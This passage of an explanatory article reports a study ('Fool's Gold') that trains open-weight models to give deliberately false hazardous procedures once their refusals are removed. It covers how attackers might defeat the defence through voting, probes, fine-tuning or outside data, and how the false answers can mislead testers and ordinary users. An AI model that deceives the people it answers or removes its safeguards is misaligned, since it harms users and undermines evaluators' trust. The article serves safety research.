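For three of the other models that passed, voting recovered too few procedures even from the undefended version, so a low score for the defended version would not have shown that the defense worked. For Qwen3.5-122B, the figure was 37.5%, but human checkers found that too few of the reference answers were complete, and he treats that result as exploratory.

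Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.5-27B differ in how their errors are distributed. An attacker who accepted a procedure only when the vote on its details across 64 answers was decisive accepted 13 of 24 procedures from Qwen3.5-27B, and all 13 were correct. The model's false values were too scattered for any of them to win the vote, so it deceives an attacker who reads one answer but not one who reads 64.

In a larger test on Qwen3-14B with 74 requests, the attacker accepted 15 procedures, and ten of them contained a false critical detail because the same wrong value had come up often enough to win the vote. An attacker who trusted clear majorities would have been wrong two times in three, compared with about one time in 50 on the undefended model. As with honeywords, the attacker ends up with a false item that passes the best available test. The effect was weaker on gemma-4-31B, where two of the five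 accepted procedures were false.

An attacker who can check details does better. Russinovich calculated that an attacker able to test every candidate value for every critical detail of Qwen3-14B's answers would get complete procedures for 41.7% of requests. For the rest, the attacker could reject the false values but would have no true ones to replace them. Of 100 critical details, 20 never appeared correctly in any of the 64 answers.

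### Detecting a falsehood and recovering the truth

With most of the decoys described so far, an attacker who recognises the false items can find the real one. For example, a thief who can identify all 19 honeywords in a list knows that the remaining entry is the password. An altered model's answers, however, may all be false, so recognising them as false does not reveal the correct answer.

A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a neural network as it runs, can easily detect flawed answers from Qwen3-14B. A probe trained on answers labelled as flawed or sound achieved an AUC of 0.969, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A method that needed no labels reached between 0.89 and 0.92. Classifiers that read only the text gave mixed results, with an AUC of 0.927 in one test and 0.557 in another.

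The defence itself creates most of this signal. On the undefended model, where errors are ordinary mistakes, the AUC was at most 0.66. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found a similar pattern in models instructed to fake harmful answers. The fakes fooled every automatic grader that read only the output, but probes flagged more than 99% of them and fewer than 5% of ordinary answers.

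Fool's Gold therefore fails the usual standard of indistinguishability against an attacker with a good probe, who can filter out flawed answers by keeping only about one in eight. But an answer without a fatal flaw may still be incomplete. In one set of 6,272 answers from the defended model, only 34 had every critical detail right.

The probes were also much worse at separating false from true among answers to the same request (AUC 0.53, hardly better than guessing). When Russinovich used them to guide the voting, the attacker recovered complete procedures for at most 13.6% of requests, even with all the labels. Getting the labels is also an obstacle, because whoever supplies them has to know which answers are correct. A person who downloads an altered model and asks it a question in a chat window has neither the labels nor the probe.

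These tests cover one model, and the one that resisted voting best. On Qwen3.5-27B, an attacker can recover most procedures without a probe.

### What an informed attacker can do

Attackers can learn the method from the paper, and anyone who downloads the model has all its parameters. Russinovich therefore tested attackers who knew about the deception but lacked correct information about the subject. After each of five variants of refusal removal on Qwen3-14B, 91% to 96% of answers were still flawed. He also looked for a separate "deception" component that an attacker could remove in the same way as the refusals. Removing the best candidate improved the results by about nine points more than removing random components. Rewording the requests helped little, since 84% of answers were still flawed, compared with 16% from the undefended model.

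Further training does not necessarily help such an attacker. When Russinovich trained the model to comply more fully, without checking whether its answers were correct, 53% to 65% of its answers had fatal flaws, compared with 7% to 8% for an undefended model given the same training. The training rewarded the false answers because they were detailed and direct. A variant of this attack reduced the share of flawed answers to between 26% and 32%, still more than twice the undefended rate.

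Extra training on harmless material produced a more misleading improvement. It cut the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 42%, but the share of critical details that the model stated correctly stayed at 16%, compared with 52% for the undefended model. The answers had become vaguer, leaving out details that the model had previously got wrong. Someone who measured only the flaws would have concluded that the attack was working.

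An attacker can weaken the deception by training the model on correct information from elsewhere. When the attacker used dangerous material from an outside source, without verifying it, the share of flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%. The share of correct details rose from 16% to 38%, still below the 53% that the undefended model reached in this test. Russinovich repeated the training with deliberately falsified material and the defended model did not improve at all, so the improvement came from the correct information rather than the extra training itself.

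An attacker may not need to train the model to use such information. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a document containing the answer. Russinovich did not test attackers who look details up in this way.

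The defence is useless if a clean copy of the same model is public, because the attacker can remove the refusals from that copy instead. It can therefore protect only a model's first release. All eight models in the experiments were already public in their original form, so they stood in for unreleased models.

A comparable model from another developer would presumably be almost as useful to an attacker as a copy of the defended model without the deception. The deception therefore offers little protection unless the defended model can provide dangerous information that no undefended open-weight model can. A leading developer's model might meet that condition until a competitor published a similar model without the defence.

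In terms of Kerckhoffs's principle, the correct information is the secret that must be kept. The developer does not control that information, and nobody can replace a fact of chemistry published in a textbook the way they would replace a leaked key. But an attacker without access to such sources cannot work out the missing details just from knowing how Fool's Gold works.

### Harm from false answers

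Instructions that fail can still injure the person following them, as well as neighbours and emergency workers, because the error may produce something more dangerous than the correct procedure would have. In an audit of 448 answers, Russinovich found that 6.9% of those from defended models might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Among the 1,408 false answers written for training, the share was 8.8%.

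These figures count only the extra danger caused by errors. They leave out the harm the defence is meant to reduce, which occurs when an undefended model gives an attacker instructions that work. Nobody has measured the two on a common scale, so it is unclear whether the defence prevents more harm than it causes. The case for deception is strong if the correct procedure could kill thousands of people and the false one would injure whoever tried it. The case is weaker if the correct procedure is less dangerous, especially if most attackers could find it elsewhere.

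Screening out false answers whose errors add danger could reduce the risk. Russinovich did this during training for only one model, Qwen3.5-122B, and checked most of the others afterwards. He says the study does not establish a safe way to falsify dangerous procedures.

The defence can also mislead people who mean no harm. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models altered by one method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. According to The Irish Times, the maker of one popular tool said that people had downloaded models altered with it 13 million times. Some of these users want a model that does not refuse harmless questions, and they may act on a confident, wrong answer.

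Russinovich trained the models on chemical and biological hazards, but Qwen3-14B also made such errors in instructions for other harmful tasks. Responses to requests for persuasive text, which involve no procedure to falsify, were unaffected. More worryingly, after refusal removal, the defence also reduced the share of correct answers on a test of ordinary laboratory protocols, where the models should have been accurate. The reduction averaged 2.9 percentage points across seven models and was 9.8 points for gpt-oss-20b.

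The defended gpt-oss-20b also stated specific wrong values about five points more often before anyone had altered it. This makes the published model less accurate for ordinary users, and the pass criteria did not cover it. The average loss of correct answers across the seven published models was smaller, at 1.0 to 1.4 points.

The false answers could also mislead safety testers, who sometimes remove a model's refusals to find out how much help it could give an attacker. Many testers rely on automatic graders. One test that Russinovich used awards points for including certain content, and when he falsified 24 high-scoring answers, none lost any points. A tester who used this test would overestimate the danger from a defended model, while one who checked correctness might underestimate what an attacker with outside information could get.

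*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* argues against encouraging models to deceive, even though deception can frustrate attackers. Dishonesty learned for harmful requests might spread to other subjects, and it undermines trust in the model generally. The results for gpt-oss-20b give this objection some support, but they do not show that the model had become more broadly dishonest. Someone could also use the training method to plant falsehoods that appear under conditions they choose. Partly for this reason, Russinovich published his detection methods alongside the training method.

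He has not released any defended model, and he says that a release would need a public notice that altered versions may confidently give false answers. The notice would weaken the defense only a little, since the deception does not depend on attackers being ignorant of the method. Innocent users would learn not to rely on an altered copy. An attacker who read the notice would still not know the correct details, but might choose another model.

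The notice protects only people who see it. Someone who alters a model and uploads it under a new name can leave the notice out, and a company may build the copy into a product without telling customers which model it uses. Russinovich therefore also asks for a provenance signal that identifies where an altered model came from, but he has not built or tested one.
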